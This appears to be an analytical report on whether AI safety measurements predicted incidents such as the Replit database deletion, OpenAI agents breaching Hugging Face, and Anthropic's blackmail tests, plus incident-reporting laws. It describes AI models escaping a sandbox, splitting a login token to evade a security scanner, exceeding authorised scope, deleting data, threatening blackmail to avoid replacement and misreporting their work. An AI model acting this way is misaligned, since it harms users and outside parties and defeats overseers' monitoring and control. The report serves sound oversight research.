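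Separating the development and live databases lowers the chance that a destructive command does harm, because the agent can then destroy only the development copy. It doesn't make the model less likely to issue such a command. If Replit had published how often its agent ran unauthorised commands, customers would have learned about the model's behaviour but not about its access to live data. That access was a feature of Replit's product, so a test of the model alone would not have covered it.

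Other companies' figures could not have replaced the missing trend. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) had introduced Codex, a coding agent that ran each task in its own cloud container without internet access. An agent confined this way cannot delete a live database elsewhere on the internet, so Lemkin would have learned nothing from even a perfect record for Codex about an agent connected to his database.

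Published hallucination rates were relevant to the false answer about recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows better that AI systems "lie" and would have challenged the answer. Challenging it would have shortened his alarm but not prevented the deletion.

### A model that worked for hours

The fourth incident involved an internal OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. In about May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the failures.

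In one incident, staff had the model attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness, got through and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the technique, and several later record entries cite it. The effect outside the company was unauthorised but apparently harmless.

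In the other case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the system that scored the task. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the full token. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

A short test can miss failures that occur in longer tasks, for two reasons. The simpler one is that every extra step is another chance to fail. If each step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action, about 5% of 50-step tests would contain one, compared with 86% of 2,000-step runs.

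Some failures also take time to appear. The escape from the sandbox took an hour of searching, so a test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no escapes, however often OpenAI repeated it. Earlier models had given up at this point, so testers who designed tests around those models' behaviour had little reason to run them longer.

This incident had more public precedent than the other three. In 2024 o1-preview had already used an exposed service to get around an impossible task, so this kind of failure was known. The tasks were longer this time, and OpenAI acknowledged that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss unwanted actions. Its existing tests had also missed a shortcut it calls calculator hacking, although that shortcut did not depend on longer tasks.

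### What a better test would have needed

Each company would have needed to change its testing in a different way. Google needed to test a wider range of requests. xAI needed to repeat its tests whenever the instructions changed, with real threads from X as input. Replit needed to test the model together with the permissions it had in a customer's project. OpenAI needed tests that ran as long as the work did.

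*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that even a modest change in set-up, such as a different test format, could shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The size of the gap could not be predicted from any one format, so developers cannot apply a standard correction. The paper recommends testing the range of set-ups that developers and their customers intend to use. That would have helped most with Replit, whose fault was already present at the time of testing, but it would not have helped with the instructions xAI added afterwards unless xAI had tested again.

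### Tests that incidents created

Companies often start measuring a behaviour after it has caused trouble. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests only after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It also wrote new adversarial tests based on the long-running model's failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in real use.

That claim is plausible, but OpenAI gives no rates from before and after. At about the same time, it also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, so the new tests may account for only part of any improvement.

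OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. OpenAI noted that the model may act differently in a replay. The replays also tested the safeguards only on known failures.

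OpenAI restored limited access and, on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the same day, it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents were taking hacking tests, not working for staff, so the finding may still be correct. But the lessons from agents working for staff had not prevented a much worse failure during testing.

OpenAI seems to have added tests for destructive actions by coding agents to its system cards after the Replit incident. In its September 2025 card for GPT-5-Codex, its summary of the model's safety training covered harmful tasks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), but not accidental deletion. By February 2026, the card for GPT-5.3-Codex had a section headed "Avoid data-destructive actions". The tests may have first appeared in a card between those two, so the exact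 date is uncertain. The order of events does not prove that the Replit incident prompted them.

The February card also scored older models on the test, which gave readers a trend:

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

If the score is the share of tests passed, failures fell from 34% to 12%. Based on OpenAI's figures, we would then expect fewer deletions only if use of these agents in risky settings grew less than 2.8-fold over the same period.

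Reports of deletions continued with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 the head of OthersideAI reported that it had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task, and a developer reported losing a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a commentary that collects these cases, states that every reported deletion happened in a mode that gave the agent full access with no sandbox. Three users' own accounts can't show how common the problem is or whether the new model was worse than its predecessor.

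These users, unlike Lemkin, had a published warning. OpenAI's June preview card for GPT-5.6 classed unauthorised destructive actions as level 3 misbehaviour, a category that had become more common since GPT-5.5. But a reader who looked only at the earlier destructive-action scores would have expected improvement.

### How much of the recorded harm do developers anticipate?

Four incidents can show why measurements fail but not how often. The largest comparison of developers' warnings with recorded harm is in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. Each card describes one model and is usually much shorter than the largest developers' system cards.

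Of the cards, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections said nothing substantive, mostly because developers had not filled in the default template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from other cards. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the risks into categories, and its choices matched human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50. They then sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

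| Category | Share of developers' stated risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

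The biggest gap is in malicious use, which made up 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks developers listed. Most of those incidents were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. Academic researchers came closer, with malicious use making up 17% of the 967 risks in a separate collection, but misinformation also made up a smaller share of their risks than of incidents.

Developers named the categories that make up over half of the recorded incidents, but such broad matches are weak evidence of foresight. Rao and colleagues found that many entries were vague. In one card, the developer warned that its model "makes mistakes". A warning like that would not have made any of the four incidents in 2024 to 2026 easier to prevent.

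The comparison is also limited because most cards on Hugging Face describe small models that few people use, so the cards and the incidents in the database usually concern different products. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) note in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that the database is biased towards publicised cases, so a missing incident doesn't prove that a risk is absent.

Kornilova and colleagues, who include the database's founder, argue that matching incidents by product or company name is unreliable because a widely used model is involved in incidents from many unrelated uses. They recommend matching by intended use, and describe software that writes a short statement of purpose for each incident and compares it with a company's planned use. With this method, the owner of a different coding agent connected to a live database could have learned from Lemkin's case, whichever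 model the agent ran on.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark scores before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Among the reasons it gives are that models can find shortcuts through some test formats and that nobody can design tests for every future failure. It concludes that understanding a system's risk in practice requires studying real deployments.

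Some of that study already happens in private. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said they evaluated deployed systems with internal tests, not published benchmarks. The tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and one interviewee described them as constantly adapting. Only one of the five regularly updated his published benchmark. The others had little incentive to do so, and one said he did not know whether anybody used his.

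Five people recruited largely through the researchers' contacts cannot represent the whole field. But if their experience is typical, companies keep private the measurements most likely to resemble real use, and outsiders cannot tell whether an incident with no published trend before it also surprised the company.

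## Which published warnings were not followed by incidents?

A study that starts from incidents and looks back for earlier trends leaves out every warning that was not followed by an incident. Some of those warnings were based on trends that later reversed. Others concerned behaviour that models readily showed in tests but that nobody has clearly documented in ordinary use.

### Truthfulness and model size

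*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) suggested that larger models were less truthful. It tested GPT-3 and three other families of models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. When the answers were judged by hand, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

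Lin and colleagues expected this result because language models learn to predict text, and people write down their misconceptions. Asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The small models scored better partly because they said little, and any answer without a false statement counted as truthful, even "No comment".

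The researchers also chose questions in a way that worked against the largest GPT-3. They discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used that experience to write 380 more. This is a weaker explanation for the same trend in the other model families, which they had not used to choose questions.

By early 2025 the trend had reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores also seemed to improve with size in recent base models, which have learned only to predict text. Assistants still scored substantially higher than base models of similar general ability, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant probably explains much of the improvement. In 2021 Lin and colleagues had recommended this kind of training over simply building larger models.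 Developers may therefore have prevented part of what the trend predicted.

The size at which the trend turns seems to depend on how a developer trains its models. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared the scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In 14 families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among the smaller models, then rose with it among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. These estimates are rough. For the best-studied family, the 95% confidence interval is 2.9 to 13.4 billion. GPT-3 still showed the old trend at 175 billion, so size alone cannot explain the reversal.

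The reversal is also less certain than it sounds, because it rests largely on a multiple-choice version of the test. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could score 79.6% on that version without using the questions. The test's creators replaced it with a two-choice version, though they found little sign that models had exploited the flaw. *Judging by the cover* describes a basic classifier that uses only six features of an answer's style and picks the true answer on the new version 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's score may therefore rise because it has become better at taking tests. The creators were unsure whether larger models now do better on the original open-ended questions.

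The court cases are a poor match for the 2021 warning, which was about models repeating popular misconceptions. In one, a lawyer cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", a case that a chatbot had invented.

### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models perform worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of results on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on other developers' models, including private ones, so that a task could not win because of a quirk of one model family. They gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 entries, and no entry met the criteria for a higher prize.

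One winning task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions. For example, models had to complete "A beagle is not a type of ..." with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guessed and scored about 50%. Larger models linked beagles to dogs but missed the "not", so they chose "dog" and scored below 50%. A still larger model might account for the "not", and accuracy would then rise again.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether performance that falls as models grow later rises again. It used PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the Inverse Scaling Prize contest. Performance still fell with size on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. A prediction that performance would keep falling on all 11 tasks would have been wrong about seven.

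The table shows six of the tasks. The last column comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks and varied how long the models reasoned. Because the study varied reasoning time rather than model size, the column shows how newer models performed but does not extend the earlier curves.

| What the model must do | As PaLM models grew (2022) | As newer models reasoned for longer (2025) |
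|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid logical deduction | Fell, then rose | Above 98% at every length |
| Answer a question containing "not" | Fell, then rose | Flat |
| End a famous phrase in a new way | Fell, then rose | Rose for o3 and o4-mini, fell for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Choose the fact that adds information | Fell | Flat |
| Break a repeating pattern | Fell | Rose for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Ignore an instruction hidden in the input | Fell | Not among the nine tasks |

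An upward turn did not mean that a model had mastered the task, and Wei and colleagues warned that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest. But adding one solved example to the prompt made all four of the curves that had kept falling level off or turn upward, so even these trends depended on the prompt.

The hidden-instruction task matters most for security, and its trend reversed in the opposite direction, from improving to worsening. Larger models were at first better at copying or capitalising a sentence as told, but beyond a certain amount of training, models became more likely to obey a command placed inside the sentence. Because trends reversed in both directions, McKenzie and colleagues concluded that scaling trends predict the behaviour of larger models less reliably than researchers had thought.

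Researchers keep reporting behaviour that worsens as models reason for longer or get larger. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects while distracting them with irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. On another test, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival the longer it reasoned. In October 2026, *On the Limits of Scale* reported 13 visual tasks, including jigsaws, on which larger models did worse in at least three of four families.

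### Blackmail in tests

The most widely reported warning of 2025 was that models would blackmail people. Anthropic described the behaviour in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model read fictional emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to the card, as quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison, the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

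The next month, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model could read a fictional company's email and act without supervision. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. According to iAfrica, the rate was 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1. Some models also leaked confidential information to competitors. The Jerusalem Post reports that the most likely triggers were the prospect of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goals.

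These results show that different companies' models behaved alike in mid-2025, but not whether blackmail was becoming more or less common from one model to the next, so they are not a behaviour trend. The rates also do not measure how often a real assistant would be in such a situation. Anthropic built scenarios in which harming someone was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, so 96% is the rate among models already in that position.

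Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints that passage. Anthropic's category covered blackmail and any other case in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-known case from ordinary use came in February 2026 and involved Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. According to Willison (2026), an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled as suitable for beginners. The agent called itself "MJ Rathbun" and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about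 him.

404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the agent's post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The agent claimed that he had rejected its code because he had decided AI agents were not welcome, not because anything was wrong with it. Mossdorf's *WTF* dates the rejection to the day before Shambaugh discovered the post. The agent later apologised, according to Matt's blog note *Misaligned PRs*.

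In this case, as in Anthropic's test, an agent attacked the reputation of a person who had blocked what it was trying to do. But the differences are larger. This agent published its accusations straight away instead of threatening to, it did not use a secret, and nobody was about to replace it. Its user may also have given it a personality or instructions that encouraged the post, so it is hard to know how much came from the model. The case therefore does not fulfil a prediction that an agent would blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down.

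A person may have written the post. 404 Media points out that humans clearly produced much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Matt raises the same worry but thinks that this agent was real. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained quotations that AI had made up.

The Hugging Face break-in better fits Anthropic's broader category. Those agents were taking tests, but they knowingly went outside their tasks and harmed a real company. Whether the 2025 study counts as a false alarm depends on how the forecaster words the warning. A warning that agents would harm outsiders when their goals were blocked came true within 13 months, but a warning that agents would blackmail their managers has no clear match.

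### When a warning has no matching incident

A warning may not be followed by an incident because the developer acted on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

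OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which is how a behaviour trend should work in practice. The original news report did not name the tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh those results against an improvement reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*: the new model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a worse version of GPT-4o because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

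The decision also means nobody will learn how accurate those tests were. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented incidents in which it deleted users' files or misled users about its work, or the model may have been harmless. In either case, a simple count would include a warning with no incident after it. To tell which was true, somebody would need to observe a similar model that a developer released despite similar results.

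Harm can also go unseen. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing, and Rai reports that the company expects it may find more incidents. Blackmail is especially likely to stay hidden, because a victim who gives in has a strong reason to keep quiet. If ten cases had happened and each had an independent 1 in 50 chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

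A warning may also have no matching incident because the conditions for the harm do not exist yet. To repeat the blackmail scenario, an agent would need access to private email, permission to send messages unsupervised, a reason to fear replacement and a compromising secret about the right person. Few assistants in 2025 met all of these conditions. If 1,000 real agents had been in that position, with all of their actions visible, and none had resorted to blackmail, we could be 95% confident that the real rate was below 0.3%, and the 96% rate in the test would be a very poor guide to it. With only two such agents, the same confidence limit would be 78%, so we would learn almost nothing from the absence of blackmail. Nobody publishes how many agents have been in that position.

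One warning about a released model is still open. In simulated hacking tasks, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attack software suppliers outside the permitted targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, while GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope.

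AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and thought the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected some of its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the rise predicted harm in customer use. If no such harm follows, OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented it.

### How unrelated measures seem to predict incidents

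These reasons make it easy to excuse a warning that was not followed by an incident. The opposite mistake is to credit a measure unrelated to the incident. When there are hundreds of published measures, someone looking back after an incident can usually find one that had been getting worse.

Suppose that researchers publish 200 measures of model behaviour, about as many as the 210 safety benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, and that none of them has any connection with real incidents. Each has a 5% chance of showing a convincing rise by luck, so about ten will do so. Ten incidents then happen. After each one, an investigator checks the ten measures that seem most relevant. The chance that at least one of those ten had risen is

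1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

On average, the investigator will conclude that published trends foreshadowed four of the ten incidents, even though the measures have no predictive value. If the investigator accepts any rise as a warning, each measure has about a 50% chance of qualifying. The chance that at least one of ten measures qualifies is then 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so almost every incident will appear to have had a warning.

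Counting the warnings as well as the incidents does not fully solve the problem. If each incident draws its ten relevant measures at random, about four of the ten chance rises will match some incident and six will be false alarms. Chance would then produce a 40% success rate, which could look like forecasting skill. The exact percentages would differ for real measures, which tend to rise and fall together because they often test the same models.

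It is easy to make a match like this with real cases, even without evidence of a connection. Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything. A writer could link this to the quiz with the added "not", on which larger models had done worse. McKenzie and colleagues had warned that a model that missed a "not" might do what it had been told to avoid. But there is no evidence that Replit's agent misread the word, and scores on the quiz had risen again with the largest PaLM model three years before the deletion.

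An investigator who knows whether an incident followed can also choose between measures of the same models. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating rose in one set of AISI's results and fell in the other, while its figures for attacks on suppliers rose. The rise in attacks would look like an obvious warning if an incident had followed, but the fall in cheating would look like reassurance if the year had passed without one.

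Selecting results in hindsight affects trends as well as matches. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models systematically beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, averaging 66.1% against 41.5%. The 115 problems were chosen because small models did better on them, so a large gap was inevitable. Some may be real cases of inverse scaling, but confirming that requires testing new problems of the same kind.

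The Inverse Scaling Prize did better, because its organisers published the number of entries, 99, and tested them on models that the entrants had not seen. But entrants had already checked their ideas on GPT-3, so nobody knows how many tasks they tried and dropped before submitting. Tests on the private models showed that a trend held across developers, but not whether it would continue in a much larger model.

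### What a fair test would need

A fair test starts with a forecast, written before the outcome is known, that names the measure, the kind of incident, and the models and settings it covers. For the blackmail study, it could have been "a deployed agent will threaten a named person to avoid being replaced". The matplotlib case would not match that forecast, and nobody could widen the wording afterwards to include it. OpenAI has taken this first step for misbehaviour rates by fixing its forecasts before inspecting the results.

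A forecast also needs a deadline, because without one nobody can call it a false alarm. If the blackmail forecast had allowed two years from June 2025, it would still be open. The right period depends on how quickly the conditions for the harm are spreading. A forecaster could also check those conditions early, for example by tracking how many agents can send email without approval.

Testing whether warnings predict incidents requires counting every warning under the same rules, including unremarkable ones and those not followed by incidents, and comparing the number of correct warnings with the number expected by chance. It would help if the person matching incidents to forecasts did not know which measures had risen. Warnings that a developer acted on, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6.1 Astra, should be counted separately, because the absence of an incident could mean either that the warning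 was wrong or that acting on it prevented harm.

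## How much time passed between warning and incident?

A forecast needs a deadline, and one way to set it is to look at how long past warnings took to come true. That time depends on which warning you count from. The table below shows the time from four starting points to three incidents: the release of the flattering ChatGPT update, the first time OpenAI's agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*.

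| Start of the clock | ChatGPT update, 24 April 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 11 July 2026 | *Mata* ruling, 22 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration in research | 28 months before (December 2022) | About 10 years before | 6 to 18 months after (2024) |
| Report in a system card | 8 months before, on emotional reliance only (August 2024) | 22 months before (September 2024) | 22 months after (April 2025) |
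| Last outside warning | None for the updated model | 15 days before (26 June 2026) | None |
| Signals inside the company | Before release, date unpublished | 46, 14 and 6 days before (26 May, 27 June, 5 July) | None published |

The ten-year gap before the Hugging Face incident starts with an experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites the experiment as an early case of reward hacking.

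In the court cases, measurement came after the incidents. People already knew that chatbots make things up, but the Stanford test of legal research tools was published in 2024, and OpenAI reported o3's doubled hallucination rate in April 2025. The study showing that fabricated legal citations had become more common again was published in June 2026, three years after *Mata*. A lawyer in 2025 could have learned more from the court rulings than from any published rate.

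The date of the incident can be as debatable as the date of the warning. On 26 May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, working on an unrelated task, found six Hugging Face users' publicly exposed access tokens. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for reaching the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it was an unauthorised use of real people's accounts. If we count the May event as the incident, METR's report of 26 June came a month after the incident instead of 15 days before it.

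### Why early warnings were vague and specific ones came late

The intervals were long for warnings about a kind of failure. Researchers can demonstrate a failure as soon as one model shows it in a game or an invented conversation. Harm comes only when a sufficiently capable model meets the wrong circumstances, and nobody can predict from the demonstration when that will happen. For example, when o1-preview got around its broken hacking exercise in 2024, it could solve only a few per cent of professional-level challenges.

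A forecaster who read the o1 card in September 2024 and expected a break-in within a year would have counted the warning as a false alarm. An 18-month deadline would have expired in March 2026, four months before the break-in. The 28 months of warning for sycophancy seem overstated, because the 2022 study did not measure the update's worst effects, such as encouraging impulsive decisions.

A warning about a particular model can't come before the model exists, which limits how early it can be. OpenAI began the reinforcement learning that produced the Hugging Face prototype in May or June 2026, so any measurement of that model's behaviour was at most about ten weeks old when the break-in began. The maximum warning time gets shorter as developers train new models more often.

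METR's report was specific about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concerned cheating on coding tasks. It did not cover the prototype or give readers any reason to think of Hugging Face. Even readers who believed all of it would have struggled to find anything useful to do in the next 15 days.

### When system cards appear

The public cannot use a system card until the developer publishes it, usually on the day of release but sometimes later. The card that warned about emotional reliance on GPT-4o came out three months after the text version of the model reached ChatGPT. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and OpenAI published none for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

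A card published on release day gives no advance warning to someone who opens ChatGPT that morning, but a hospital that adopts the model six months later has had six months to read about its faults. The time is shortest when a developer replaces the model behind a popular product for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with the April update.

Figures in a card may also need correcting before anyone can use them. Anthropic published hack rates for impossible coding tasks in May 2025, 14 months before the Hugging Face break-in, but corrected the faulty ones only in August, which cuts the interval to 11 months. OpenAI published its full card for GPT-5.6, including the 12% cheating rate AISI measured, two days before the break-in. AISI published its account of the model's attempt on AISI's infrastructure, the closest precedent, ten days after the break-in.

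The prototype had no card, so people outside the company got no advance warning from one, and would have got none however long OpenAI had kept using the model.

### Signals that staff saw

OpenAI had earlier and more specific warning than any outsider. According to its technical report, the first sign came on 20 April, 82 days before the break-in, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the internal package server. On 8 May another agent, working on a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open, tried and failed to make the server fetch them from the internet.

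These events became a warning only when someone noticed the behaviour. The first such case in the report was around 26 May, when an internal team saw some of the activity. That left 46 days, and 40 of them had passed by 5 July, when the security team opened an incident after the server failed. The leaders handling that incident did not know how important the message board was, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

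OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and 47 hours later agents were using it to reach the internet again. On 10 July an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the others. Nineteen hours later, agents were reading secrets from Hugging Face's servers. A team that reviewed such activity once a day could easily have missed its last chance to step in.

The delay may also have made the attack more likely. OpenAI trained the prototype while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. It found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, which probably made it easier for them to think of using the server as a message board during the tests. Stopping the activity in May could have changed the model's behaviour as well as closing a security hole.

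The alert came on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, a systematic search for ways into other machines on a network, and responders found that agents were using the package server to move through the network. After the alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

That advice is easier to defend if most similar alerts were false alarms, but OpenAI doesn't report how many were. If staff received 50 such alerts a month and one mattered, stopping the run every time would mean 49 needless stops. However, the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real when they gave the advice, so a high rate of false alarms excuses it less than it would have an hour earlier.

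OpenAI has since reversed the default for serious alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on its staff's use of coding agents, and is now extending it to training and testing.

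OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings in its report. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover May and June, because OpenAI had set its scope as 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* covers the earlier signals but relies on OpenAI's report. OpenAI's account is embarrassing enough to be credible, though the company may have missed other signals or chosen not to publish them.

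Anyone who depended on OpenAI to notice the breach of Hugging Face had no advance warning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

The ChatGPT update is a second case of a signal that staff saw and did not act on. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI has not said how long before the release the testers raised this, so the time between warning and incident can't be calculated.

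### Would reporting rules have given more time?

The most relevant law in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. They must publish a report on a new model before or when they deploy it, and a system card can serve as that report. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, other than those who mainly help to develop or test it, so a prototype that stays inside the company needs no public report.

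SB 53 separately requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so neither Hugging Face nor any other potential victim would see them. These provisions do not require a summary before internal use begins.

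A quarterly schedule could also have missed the Hugging Face warnings. If the due date fell at random in a 91-day quarter, it would have had about a 50% chance (46/91) of falling between 26 May and 11 July, and a 15% chance of falling in the 14 days after the June alert. Even if it had fallen in one of those periods, OpenAI would have had to judge the behaviour relevant to a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

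Incident reports could arrive sooner. Developers in California have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and summaries on internal use every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On 18 November 2026, a panel advising California's governor proposed cutting the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

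Suppose that the activity behind the June alert had been reportable and that the clock had started on 27 June. The latest date for a report would have been:

| Rule | Report due | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 12 July | None, one day late |
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 11 days |
| California panel's proposal, 48 hours | 29 June | 12 days |

The first assumption is doubtful. SB 53 lists four types of critical safety incident, and three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit such deception. That exception might not apply to ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking, but a lawyer could argue that breaking into a package server is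 not deception. A shorter deadline would help little if the June activity fell outside the definition.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. The rules could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the breach.

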